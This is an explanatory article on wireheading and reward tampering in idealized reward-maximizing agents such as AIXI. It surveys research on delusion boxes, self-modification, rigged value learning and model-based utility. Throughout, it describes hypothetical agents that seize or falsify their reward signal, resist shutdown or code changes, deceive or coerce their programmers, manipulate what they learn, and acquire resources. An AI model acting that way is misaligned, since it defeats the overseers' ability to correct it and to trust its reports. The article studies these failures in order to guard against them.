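# Wireheading and the Case against Reward-Maximizing Agents Such as AIXI

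## Why would an agent built to maximize reward take control of its own reward?

In AI research, wireheading means that an agent takes control of whatever produces its reward, and so obtains high reward without doing what its designers meant to reward. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, traces the term to a 1954 neuroscience experiment in which Olds and Milner connected a bar to the reward centre of a rat's brain, so that each push sent current down a wire into the brain. Rats in such experiments kept pushing the bar even when it meant not eating.

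Since the early 2000s, several researchers have argued that a capable enough machine built to maximize reward would take control of its own reward, as the rats did but with far greater means, and would then keep people from interfering. Their usual test case is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward maximizer that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI's behaviour follows from its definition, so researchers don't have to guess at its motives.

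### Reward, utility and AIXI

Reinforcement learning uses numbers to define or train good behaviour. An agent here means any system that takes in inputs and produces actions. At each step, it acts on its surroundings and receives an observation and a number called the reward. A cleaning robot might receive 1 whenever a sensor registers a clean floor and 0 otherwise. The designers choose what earns reward and leave the method to the agent. This is appealing because they don't need to know how to do the task themselves.

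A utility function gives a number to each possible history or state of the world, and the agent ranks futures by those numbers. An agent that maximizes reward is a special case, in which the value of a history is the sum of the rewards in it. It differs from other cases in that its rewards come from outside the agent, through the reward channel, which is everything physical that produces and carries the reward, including sensors, code, memory and the people who give it.

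In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) splits the agent's input in each cycle into an ordinary observation and a reward, and has the agent maximize the sum of rewards over its lifetime. He expected that humans would eventually give the rewards, since "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". An agent that knew exactly how its environment responded to every action could calculate the best behaviour. Hutter designed AIXI for the case where the agent lacks this knowledge.

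AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis. Each hypothesis is a program that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, and a program q that is |q| bits long starts with the weight 2^(−|q|). Every additional bit halves the weight, so simple worlds count for much more than complicated ones. When an observation contradicts a program, AIXI discards it. The programs that remain, with their weights, supply the probabilities for what will happen next, and AIXI uses them to score its options:

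value of an action = the sum, over every possible next input, of (probability of that input) × (value of the history it leads to)

value of a history = the reward just received + the value of the best next action

AIXI takes the action with the highest value. An action's value is the probability-weighted sum of future rewards if AIXI takes that action and keeps choosing the highest-value action afterwards.

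Suppose AIXI has one step left and two programs still fit its history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are in a ratio of four to one, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Under the shorter program, action A earns 1 and action B earns 0.8. Under the longer one, A earns 0 and B earns 1. The expected reward is 0.8 for A and 0.64 + 0.2 = 0.84 for B, so AIXI chooses B even though A earns more under the more probable program.

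*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-authored, explains in what sense AIXI is ideal. No other agent has a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily, though AIXI does not earn the most in every one. The full calculation is uncomputable, so no computer can run AIXI. The theory also places AIXI outside its environment, so none of the programs AIXI considers contains AIXI itself.

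That last feature still leaves the reward channel within the agent's reach. For the cleaning robot, a program in which reward follows the state of the floor and one in which it follows the state of the sensor fit the same history as long as nothing interferes with the sensor. If the second program has enough weight, covering the sensor with a clean white card has a higher expected value than cleaning. The action rule contains no term for the state of the floor, and everything between the floor and the reward signal is part of the environment.

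### Dewey's case against reinforcement learning

In *Learning What to Value*, Daniel Dewey (2011) turned this observation into a general argument against using reinforcement learning to build very intelligent agents. He started from I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which highly intelligent machines repeatedly improve themselves. How well human values fared afterward would depend on those machines' goals, so it matters a great deal which goals a design method can produce.

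Dewey argues that in the real world, reinforcement learning can produce only agents whose final goal is to maximize expected reward. Such an agent pursues human goals only as a means to reward. Suppose an engineer rewards an agent for each bridge design she approves. The agent values a sound bridge because it leads to approval, and values approval because it leads to reward. If the agent finds an easier way to get reward, it no longer has a reason to design sound bridges.

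Designers will try to ensure that the agent has no easier way to get reward than achieving the human goal. They can lock the room that holds the reward hardware, have a second engineer check the first, and penalize attempts at tampering. Each measure depends on some fact about the world, such as the strength of a lock or the alertness of a supervisor. A more intelligent agent finds more ways around such facts, so the measures are least reliable against the most capable agents. Penalties are vulnerable too, because a penalty is a number sent through the same channel as the reward. Dewey concludes that reward maximizers "will often work at cross-purposes to us" and proposes instead an agent that learns which utility function is right.

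The argument's first step holds by definition for AIXI, which is a rule for maximizing expected reward. For a neural network trained with rewards, that step could be false, and many researchers reject it. The step about intelligence is an unproven generalization, but it doesn't require the agent to defeat every safeguard. The agent only has to find one route with a higher expected reward than honest work.

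The worry predates 2011. In *Technical definitions of FAI*, a mailing-list post on how one might prove that a self-improving AI stays friendly, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2005) considered a version of AIXI that provably follows the rule "maximize reward channel". He saw two ways for this to go wrong. The machine might make "reward channel" refer to an internal counter that it can easily increase, instead of the button its builders had in mind, and the proof would still hold. Or everything might work as Hutter specified, in which case, Yudkowsky wrote, AIXI would remake its entire future light cone (every place and time its actions can affect) to keep the reward channel at its maximum, without regard to anything else, including human lives. Hutter had already remarked that sufficiently intelligent agents might raise their rewards by manipulating or threatening their human teachers, though he regarded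 this as a general problem of successful AI rather than one specific to AIXI.

### Why the agent would not fall idle

Dewey argues in a footnote that an agent that rewards itself would still go on acquiring energy, space and security. This answers the suggestion, drawn from the rats, that such an agent might resemble an addict, useless to its owners but otherwise harmless.

The agent maximizes the sum of its future rewards, and even a future of full reward can end early. Hardware fails, power runs out, and the owners may reclaim the machine. Suppose an agent receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step, with a million steps ahead of it and a 1 per cent chance that somebody cuts the power halfway through. That chance lowers its expected total reward by 5,000 (1 per cent of 500,000), so a precaution that halves the risk raises the total by 2,500. The agent may well give up no reward by taking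 the precaution, because it receives full reward whether it sits still or builds a second power station. When every option gives the same immediate reward, even a tiny difference in the chance of interruption determines which one the agent chooses.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis at the Australian National University, describes a small experiment in which a scaled-down relative of AIXI had to search a maze of tiles for a reward dispenser. One tile let the agent alter its own sensors so that every later reward read as the largest whole number the software could safely handle, about 10^16. The agent explored normally until that tile came within its planning horizon of six steps, then gave up the search and went straight there. Afterwards it had no incentive to do anything useful, since "every action is bliss".

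This agent does fall idle, but nothing in its maze could take the reward away, so all of its actions are equally good and it has no reason to guard anything. It also plans only six steps ahead, whereas Dewey's agent plans over a long future in a world where breakdowns and people could interrupt its reward. The experiment does show how directly the move to the reward channel follows from the agent's rule for choosing actions. But because Aslanides built the maze to illustrate that point, the result can't tell us how often agents would find such a tile in practice.

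### The delusion box

Dewey made his argument in words. At the same 2011 conference, Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, made a closely related argument in AIXI's own formalism. They divide the environment into an inner environment, which represents the ordinary world, and a delusion box, which sits between that world and the agent. The box is a function that takes each observation from the inner environment and gives the agent another in its place. At first it passes every observation on unchanged. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, one that acts on the inner environment and one that is a program for the box, so the agent can choose what it will see. The box represents any such shortcut in real life, such as reprogramming the hardware that hands out reward.

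Ring and Orseau then compare four agents that choose actions by the same kind of rule as AIXI but differ in what they count as utility and how they weight the future.

The reward-seeking agent is AIXI's own type. Its reward is part of its observation, so it programs the box to replace the reward with 1, the maximum. How sure must it be that there is a box before it tries? Write P(DB) for the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r̄ for the reward it can expect if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Scale the values so that full reward throughout is worth 1. If the agent tries to use the box, it gets full reward provided that the box exists, so

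value of using the box > P(DB) × 1

If it does not try, it expects r̄ should the box exist, and at the very best 1 should it not:

value of not using it < P(DB) × r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) × 1 = 1 − P(DB) × (1 − r̄)

Using the box is certain to be the better choice once the first bound reaches the second, that is, once P(DB) is greater than 1 − P(DB) × (1 − r̄). Collecting the terms gives

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄)

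An agent that expects half the maximum reward by honest means (r̄ = 0.5) will use the box once it is 1/1.5, or about 67 per cent, sure that the box exists, if not sooner. For an agent that expects 90 per cent of the maximum (r̄ = 0.9), the figure is 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent. The more reward an agent expects by honest means, the more evidence of the box it needs before the argument applies.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because both bounds favour abstaining. They assume that the agent gets no reward if it tries a box that does not exist, and perfect reward if it abstains in a world without one. If honest work instead yields r̄ in either world, an agent with r̄ = 0.5 tries the box once the probability that the box exists exceeds 50 per cent. If a failed attempt also loses no reward, any probability above zero is enough. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the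 threshold, and the real one could be far lower.

The goal-seeking agent receives utility 1 once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and this utility is halved for every step it takes to get there. The box can display the shortest string of observations that counts as success. If that string is 5 observations long and the real task takes 15 steps, the agent uses the box as soon as P(DB) exceeds 2^(5−15), or about one in a thousand. The more steps the real task takes, the lower this threshold is. Replacing reward with a fixed goal doesn't prevent this, since the agent still checks the goal against its inputs.

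A prediction-seeking agent earns utility for each input it predicts correctly. It programs the box to produce perfectly predictable inputs, so it no longer has to predict the real world. Ring and Orseau add that the agent needs to make fewer mistakes to discover the box than to learn how the world behind it works, so it can take this shortcut early.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently. It gains utility by discarding hypotheses about its environment, so it looks for observations it cannot predict. It learns nothing about the inner environment from signals it has written itself and cannot use them to rule out any hypothesis about that environment. An optimal agent of this type will therefore not consistently use the box.

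This argument depends on the agent having learned about the box. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored and that its estimate of P(DB) is high enough for the argument to work. AIXI is not guaranteed to meet that assumption, since Aslanides reports, from earlier work by Orseau, that it explores too little to reach optimal behaviour even in the long run. An agent that never finds evidence of a box will never cross the threshold. This limits what we can predict about a particular agent at a particular time, but it offers designers little reassurance, because they would be relying on a system they built to learn never finding out about the box.

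### From reward to survival

So far, nothing in the environment can harm the four agents. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. This departs from AIXI, whose hypotheses do not include its own machinery. For comparison, they introduce a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They then argue that the optimal reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly as the survival agent does.

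As long as its code is intact, the optimal reward seeker keeps the box set to 1. If the environment overwrites the code, the reward drops to 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, so the two utility functions agree at every step. Both agents also look equally far ahead, so they choose the same actions. The task people designed the reward for no longer affects the reward seeker's choices, except where the task bears on its own safety.

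The result depends on three special assumptions. First, the environment can change the agent's code only by turning the agent into a "simpleton" that repeats a single action forever and sets the box to output 0. Second, the agent's other observations must have room for everything the world sends, so that it can falsify its reward and still see what is happening around it. Third, the equivalence applies only to optimal agents that already know their environment. For agents that must learn, Ring and Orseau say only that similar behaviour is reasonable to expect.

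The first of these assumptions matters most. If the replacement program left the box at 1, the original agent would lose nothing by being overwritten and would have no reason to resist. It protects its code only so far as its reward depends on it. The assumption is plausible, because a real machine that people shut down or repair would usually lose its self-made reward, but the paper does not prove that a wireheaded agent would resist every change made to it. Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" backed by "arguments" rather than as theorems with proofs, though they give proofs where they can.

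The second assumption marks a difference from human addiction, as the paper notes. A reward seeker needs to falsify only one number, so it can still reason, take in information and watch for threats while it collects reward. The goal seeker and the predictor have to replace what they see, which blinds them to their surroundings. For them, using the box conflicts with survival, so a goal seeker might first look for a safe state in which to use it undisturbed. The paper lists hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating with the environment as ways to reach one.

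Survival is also a poor guide to exploration. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores it. Once the agent gives this possibility enough weight, it never takes that action again, so it will not find out if the danger has passed.

They conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited to serve as a general artificial intelligence. It too tries to stay intact, since it must keep choosing intelligently to learn, but survival alone has no value to it, and it keeps dealing with the real world. However, when Aslanides tested agents of this family in a maze with a source of random noise, two that sought out unpredictable observations got stuck on the noise and stopped exploring, because noise is always surprising even though there is nothing to learn from it. A third agent,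 which used a different measure of information gained, explored normally.

Even that third agent, which avoids the delusion box and keeps its attention on the world, does not value human welfare. Its utility depends only on what it learns, so it values an experiment that ruins a city as much as a harmless one that is equally informative. It would also have the usual reasons to take over resources that help it learn and to stop people from switching it off.

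## Does replacing reward with a utility function solve the problem?

Dewey's *Learning What to Value* describes an observation-utility maximizer, which, unlike the knowledge-seeking agent, can have a goal that people choose. It predicts the future as AIXI does but replaces the sum of rewards with a fixed utility function U of the whole interaction history. That history consists of every action the agent takes and every observation it receives up to some final step.

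value of an action = the sum, over every possible complete history, of (probability of that history if the agent takes the action) × U(history)

The designers write U before they switch the agent on, so no reward needs to come in from outside.

The change complicates AIXI's mathematics because some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that return inputs for a while and then stop, so a general U must also assign values to histories that break off. One common interpretation is that the agent dies at the break. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the break can just as naturally represent total ignorance of what comes next, and they work out how an agent would calculate expected utility under that interpretation.

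### Would the agent rewrite its own goal?

Dewey argues that an agent with U inside it would not replace U with a function that gives everything the top score, because it scores every plan with the U it has now. If the cleaning robot considers swapping its goal and then sitting idle, it predicts dirty floors, which its current U scores poorly. For the same reason, it would not falsify its memories by writing "ten rooms cleaned" in its log and stopping there, since the history it predicts contains a forged entry and no cleaning.

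Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into theorems. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with the constant 1. What it does next depends on how it calculates value:

- If it scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment, it makes the change, because every position will then be worth 1.
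- If it scores the future with its present function and foresees how the change would affect its play, it leaves the function alone, because its future self would win fewer games.
- If it uses its present function but overlooks the effect on its play, it is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident.

They prove that if an agent judges outcomes by its present utility function and foresees the effects of changing itself, every optimal policy makes only harmless changes to the agent. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) had proved the weaker result that at least one optimal policy makes no changes. The stronger result supports Dewey, but it assumes that the agent knows what each self-modification will do.

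The drawback of this protection is that the agent defends a mistaken U as firmly as a good one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates this with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks, and a user will correct it if the agent passes by. An optimal agent that judges outcomes by its current reward function and foresees the correction avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as if its current function will never change has no reason to avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds, but it also has no reason to protect its function from accidents.

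### The 2011 objections

In April 2011, readers of a draft of Dewey's paper argued online about whether his agent was really a new kind. Dewey had already conceded in the draft that observation-utility maximizers, unlike reward maximizers, have no typical behaviour, because any agent can be written as one. For any agent A, let U be 1 if every action in the history is the one A would have taken, and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximizes this U does exactly what A does. We therefore can't predict how an observation-utility maximizer will behave until we know its U.

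Tim Tyler objected that reward learners are just as flexible. He argued that if the builders choose the reward function and give a learner like AIXI enough invented memories of earning reward for the right response to each input, it could produce any finite sequence of actions short of destroying itself. Bill Hibbard argued that every observation-utility maximizer can be recast as a reward maximizer. If the reward at the last step is the utility of the history and every earlier reward is 0, the two agents behave identically. Dewey's case against reward maximizers should then also count against his own design.

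Dewey replied that a reward maximizer observes its reward, which comes from the environment. Hibbard had instead defined a number by formula and called it a reward. Dewey also distinguished an agent that seeks futures that score highly according to U from one that seeks futures in which it will assign a high score. Curt Welch rejected that distinction in a newsgroup thread named after the paper, *Learning What to Value*. He argued that any real machine needs hardware to calculate its utility, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent can tamper with that hardware, whether it counts as part of the agent or the environment.

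Welch's objection applies to some machines but not others. Suppose a chip calculates U. If the agent predicts the number the chip will output tomorrow and acts to make it large, the chip is effectively a reward channel. If the agent instead uses the chip today to score the histories it imagines, and picks the action with the best expected score, it gains nothing by tampering with the chip's future output. Dewey's formula describes this second kind of agent, but builders who train a system to predict its own future scores may get the first kind.

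Tyler also objected that fake utility is a more obvious danger than a rewritten utility function. He asked how anyone would tell a system to maximize temperature and not its perception of temperature. The theorem on self-modification doesn't answer this objection. Everitt and colleagues note that their chess agent might leave its utility function alone and still alter the chess program to report wins.

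### Tampering with the sensors

Dewey answers the problem of fake evidence by pointing out that U depends on the whole history, including the agent's actions. A well-designed U accounts for how reliable the sensors are. If the cleaning robot covers its sensor with a white card, the history includes the movements that put the card there. U can then give little or no weight to the clean readings that follow, so the robot gains nothing by covering the sensor.

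Replacing reward with a utility function U moves the whole difficulty into the design of U. Suppose U counts the steps at which the sensor reads "clean". Because U scores raw observations, the agent scores higher by fooling the sensor with the card than by mopping. For the same reason, it would use a delusion box to alter its observations, as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent does.

A better U would have to identify every history that contains tampering from motor commands and sensor readings alone. The card is one case, but the robot might also smear the lens, rewrite the sensor's software or persuade a technician to replace it. The task would be easy in Ring and Orseau's model, because a separate part of each action programs the box and U could give 0 to any history that uses it, but real actions aren't labeled this way. Dewey's design has one advantage over a penalty for tampering,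 since the agent can't intercept a penalty that is part of U. But the designers still have to anticipate the tricks of an agent that may be more intelligent than they are.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that a U that rules out this kind of tampering exists whenever some fixed policy reliably performs the task. The designers can define U to give the agent utility only for as long as it follows that policy. In a version of the grid where the agent can tape fake diamonds over its own view, U gives utility only if the agent steps up, steps right and stops. This is close to Dewey's construction for turning any agent into an observation-utility maximizer, but it has little practical use because designers who know the right policy can program it directly. Designers need a U that assigns high utility to a finished task however the agent achieves it.

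### Learning which utility function is right

Dewey's other design, the value learner, doesn't require the designers to write down the correct U. It starts with a set of candidate utility functions and a rule that gives each one a probability in the light of the agent's history:

value of an action = the sum, over every possible complete history, of (probability of that history if the agent takes the action) × (the sum, over every candidate U, of P(U | history) × U(history))

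The second sum averages the value of the history under each candidate utility function, weighted by the probability that the candidate is right given everything that happens in that history. The designers must supply P(U | history), the rule that determines what counts as evidence about the agent's goal.

The agent has a reason to learn because the weights come from the end of each possible history. The essay *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that must deliver a sandwich to someone who is equally likely to be at home or at work. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and finding out where the person is subtracts 0.1. If the drone judged every delivery by its current equal weights, either destination would be worth 0.5 even after it found out, so finding out would only reduce the total by 0.1. With the weights it will have at the end, finding out first is worth 1 −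 0.1 = 0.9 and guessing is worth 0.5.

The essay also points out that the weighted average depends only on the history, so it is itself a fixed utility function of that history. A value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximizer with a complicated U. It has the same reason not to change its goal, and its designers have the same kind of problem, except that they now have to get the learning rule right. Dewey argued in the draft that this is in some ways less demanding, and it may well be easier to say what counts as evidence about human values than to write those values down.

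The builders also have to implement learning as the formula describes. Everitt and colleagues warn that if the agent replaces its utility function as it learns, but judges plans by its current one, it will have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning.

### Can the agent steer what it learns?

Some candidate utility functions are easier to satisfy than others, so a value learner might try to ensure that an easy one turns out to be correct. Dewey claims it can't if P(U | history) is a proper posterior, meaning a probability updated on evidence by Bayes' rule. The average of the probabilities the agent might end up with must then equal the probability it has now. A question might move a candidate's probability from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but the agent must consider both outcomes equally likely.

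A small example shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose there are two equally likely candidates. One is worth at most 1 and the other at most 10, and the plan that serves one is worth nothing under the other. The agent can ask its programmer, who answers truthfully, and then do as it is told:

asking and obeying = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5

If it doesn't ask, the best it can do is follow the plan for the second candidate, which is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. Honest learning therefore pays. Now suppose the agent can also force the programmer to answer "10", or type that answer in itself. If the learning rule takes any answer at face value, the second candidate becomes certain:

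forcing the answer, taken at face value = 1 × 10 = 10

Suppose instead that the probabilities are a proper posterior over a fact that was settled before the agent acted, such as what the programmer wanted at the start. The agent would have obtained the answer "10" whatever the fact was, so the answer is no evidence and the probabilities stay at 0.5:

forcing the answer, with a proper posterior = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

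The first agent forces the answer instead of asking for it, as the second does. Dewey's claim therefore holds only if the probabilities are a posterior over a fact the agent cannot alter and correctly account for the agent's influence on the evidence. His formula doesn't guarantee this, since it accepts any rule for P(U | history).

Even a slightly wrong rule can cause trouble. If it assigns the second candidate probability q after a forced answer, forcing is worth 10q, which is more than asking is worth when q exceeds 0.55. If the second candidate were worth 100, the threshold would be 0.505.

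It also matters which fact determines the correct utility function. If that fact is what the programmer wants at the end, the agent can change it by changing the programmer's mind. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing for this by asking whether pressing a magic button that rewrote human brains would raise the agent's expected utility.

The agent also needs a model of how people's answers depend on what they want. The designers must supply this model, because the agent never observes the correct utility function and so can't check the model against it. One proposal treats people as roughly rational in pursuing their goals. But *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* notes that such a model doesn't cover data the agent has tampered with, which is the case that matters here.

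### Learning processes that an agent can rig

An agent can also manipulate its learning by refusing to ask which values are right. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes an agent that is evenly split on whether it is right to bake cakes or to kill people, and that can produce either one cake or three deaths. It knows that if it asks, the answer will be "cake", so asking is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays evenly split, and three deaths are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it kills three people without asking. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have asked.

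The agent's mistake is failing to account for what it already knows it would learn. Armstrong therefore requires that no action change the expected probability of any candidate utility function, a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics". He then shows that this isn't enough. Suppose the agent can make three of an easy option or one of a hard option, but doesn't yet know which of the two is cake. A reliable source is about to tell it that the hard option is the right one. Hearing this would lower its expected utility from 1.5 to 1, so it would rather not listen. Refusing to listen still meets the condition, because cake is equally likely to be the easy or the hard option, so the expected probability that cake is right is 0.5 either way. The condition must therefore also hold given any further fact, such as that cake is the easy option.

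Armstrong says it isn't clear how to design an agent that meets this stricter condition. Instead, he proposes adjusting the agent's utility whenever its goal changes, so that it expects neither gain nor loss from the change. Such an agent doesn't resist new values, but it would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give a general theory of these failures in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They call a learning process riggable if the agent's choices can change, on average, which reward function it learns. In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker, worth 10, or a doctor, worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask. It will ask the mother even if doing so carries a penalty of 1, since 10 − 1 = 9 is still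 more than 1, although the penalty makes that choice worse under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can produce such guaranteed losses, either with its own reward functions or with a relabelled set.

An unriggable process can still go wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns reward when its opponent wins. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one whose win is rewarded, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent reverses the rule anyway, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. To rule this out, the process must be "uninfluenceable", which means that the correct reward function depends only on the environment and the agent's actions merely reveal it.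 The example with the forced answer requires this condition.

They also trained simple agents on a 12-square version of the career problem. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent with the riggable process avoided them and went straight to the money. It expected a reward of 4.9 but earned −0.1 under the correct reward function. An agent with an uninfluenceable process went to the stethoscope and earned 0.9. The experiment is tiny and its designers built the flaw into the learning rule, but it shows that an agent can exploit such a flaw through ordinary trial and error, without great intelligence.

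Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by changing what the agent has to learn. Suppose an agent is told to maximize whatever reward function is written down and put in an envelope an hour from now. It can write that function itself, but it gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to maximize the function somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on. With this change, however, the agent may ignore a real correction that its users would not have made in the imagined case. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal in advance. They have to define what "asking" and "parent" mean in the world, for example, and the paper leaves open how to do this.

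## Can an agent's goal be tied to the world and not to its inputs?

An agent can identify a parent or a clean floor only through its own model of the world. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2011 that designers define the agent's goal in terms of that model. He illustrates the idea with his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He wants them to be happy, and he judges whether they are by his beliefs about the house, which he has inferred from what he has seen and heard. A film on television shows him things that aren't happening, but it doesn't change his beliefs about the dogs. He would also avoid anything that kept him from knowing how they were.

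### Computing utility on a learned model

A model-based utility function works in two steps. The agent first looks for the program q that best explains its history h of actions and observations, which is the one with the largest value of

P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|)

P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce those observations in response to those actions, and 2^(−|q|) is the weight AIXI uses to favour short programs. Hibbard's agent keeps only the best program, which may include chance events, whereas AIXI keeps every program that fits.

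The agent then scores the history by what that program implies about the world. Write z for a possible sequence of the program's internal states, which can represent things the agent never observes:

u(h) = the sum, over every possible z, of P(z | h, q) × U(h, z)

For the cleaning robot, z would include the state of the floor, and U would be 1 if the floor is clean. Suppose the robot covers its sensor with the white card, so that the sensor reads "clean" at every step. The robot's history includes covering the sensor, and an accurate model implies that a covered sensor reads "clean" whatever the state of the floor. If the model assigns an unmopped floor a 20 per cent chance of being clean, u is 0.2 with or without the card, and only mopping raises it.

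The robot also has a reason to keep its sensor clear, as one of Hibbard's two worked examples shows. A switch that the agent can observe directly is redrawn at random every four steps, and the agent earns 1 each time it correctly predicts the next setting. If it watches, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, an average of 0.875. It can also write its own observations, as with a delusion box, but if it keeps doing so it has to guess, and its average falls to 0.5. In the other example, the valued variable never appears in the observations at all, and the agent still leaves the box alone because it needs honest observations to infer that variable.

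Hibbard acknowledges that his two examples are not a general proof. He also notes that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model gains nothing more by observing. It then has no reason to delude itself or to keep observing.

The protection depends on the model being accurate. If the robot wrongly believes that a covered sensor still tracks the floor, the card works again. The designers also have to write U before the agent has a model, so they can only describe what the agent should look for in it. Hibbard's example is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which requires the agent to find John Smith and his health among the variables of a program it wrote itself. The description may match nothing, or several things. Hibbard assumed that algorithms for this matching would be available, and expected the approach to work in the physical world because designers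 know roughly what is in it. He later pointed out, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), that the model depends on the entire history, so a new observation can change the model and therefore the utility of everything that came before.

### Finding diamonds in a program

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI, treated the matching that Hibbard had assumed as a research problem. Its technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), criticizes a measure of intelligence that scores agents by the rewards they would earn across all computable environments. Soares and Fallenstein expect the highest scorers to be agents that seize control of their observations. Punishing such attempts would only give an agent a reason to deceive its programmers until it could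 no longer lose. They conclude that a better measure must score what happens in the environment.

People, however, state their goals in terms such as "money" or "flourishing humans", and a program's model of the world need not contain anything with those names. Soares and Fallenstein set aside the vagueness of human values by choosing a precisely defined goal, making diamond. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. The task is to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The Arbital article describes this as a very difficult open problem, even for a program that has unlimited computing power and meets no other agents like itself.

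Suppose the programmers write a function that finds and counts the carbon atoms in the agent's model that have four carbon neighbours. This works if the model is a list of atoms. But the agent chose its model for predicting observations, and it may later find a better one. Once it discovers nuclear physics, its model represents a carbon atom as an arrangement of protons, neutrons and electrons instead of a basic object. In a model based on quantum physics, the atoms are even harder to locate. A function that searches for "carbon" might now find none, so every future would score 0 and the agent would have no reason to prefer one to another. A looser search might accept anything with the right structure, including a table of atoms in a computer simulation, and the agent would then build computers instead of diamonds.

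Soares and Fallenstein call this ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things that a description of the world treats as real. They also describe a second gap in AIXI's framework. An agent that runs on a physical machine should consider only worlds that contain that machine, but nobody had worked out how to define that set of worlds or how to weight it. This matters for wireheading because an agent whose model leaves out its own hardware can't predict what tampering with that hardware would do.

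Taylor and colleagues (2016) later set out eight research areas, some meant to help people specify goals and others to limit the damage when the specification is imperfect. One area is environmental goals, which refer to the state of the world rather than the agent's sensor data.

### Reward as evidence of something else

If designers can't describe the goal in the model's terms, the agent might learn it from reward. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward an agent observes as a report that the agent may have corrupted. A person looks at the state s of the world and gives an inner reward equal to its true utility. The signal then passes through whatever the agent has done to its sensors:

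inner reward = u*(s)

observed reward = d(inner reward)

Here u* is the true utility function and d is a delusion function, which leaves the value of u* unchanged if the sensors are intact and always returns 1 if the agent has jammed them at 1. The agent sees only the observed reward and uses it as evidence about u*.

Learning from this evidence does not by itself prevent wireheading. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess agent can either reach a neutral position or lose. It has two candidate utility functions, both of which assign 0 to the neutral position. The correct one, with probability 2/3, assigns −1 to a loss, and the other, with probability 1/3, assigns +1. If the agent loses on purpose and jams its sensor at 1, the observed reward fits only the second candidate. The agent would then become certain that losing is good, so it values this plan at 1 and the neutral position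 at 0. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent of this type always values an action at its expected reward, as an ordinary reward maximizer does.

They therefore restrict which actions the agent may take. The agent can predict its reward in two ways:

- B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r in state s, given everything the agent knows about the state, including its sensors.
- C(r | s) is the total probability of the candidate utility functions that assign r to s.

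The agent may take an action only if B and C agree for every reward, in every state the action could lead to. If the agent loses and jams the sensor, B gives the reward 1 a probability of 1 and C gives it 1/3, so that plan is forbidden. Losing with an honest sensor is allowed, but it is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. Under the restriction, the value of any action reduces to

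value of an action = the sum, over every state s, of P(s | action) × (the sum, over every candidate u, of C(u) × u(s))

The observed reward no longer appears in the quantity the agent maximizes, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying it. The designers only need to be able to query two of the agent's probabilities, and they don't have to list the actions that count as tampering.

The restriction still permits some delusions. For example, a sensor jammed at 0 passes the test in the neutral position, because both candidates assign 0 there. The theorem shows that the agent has no reason to jam the sensor, and Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent with no reason to jam it won't.

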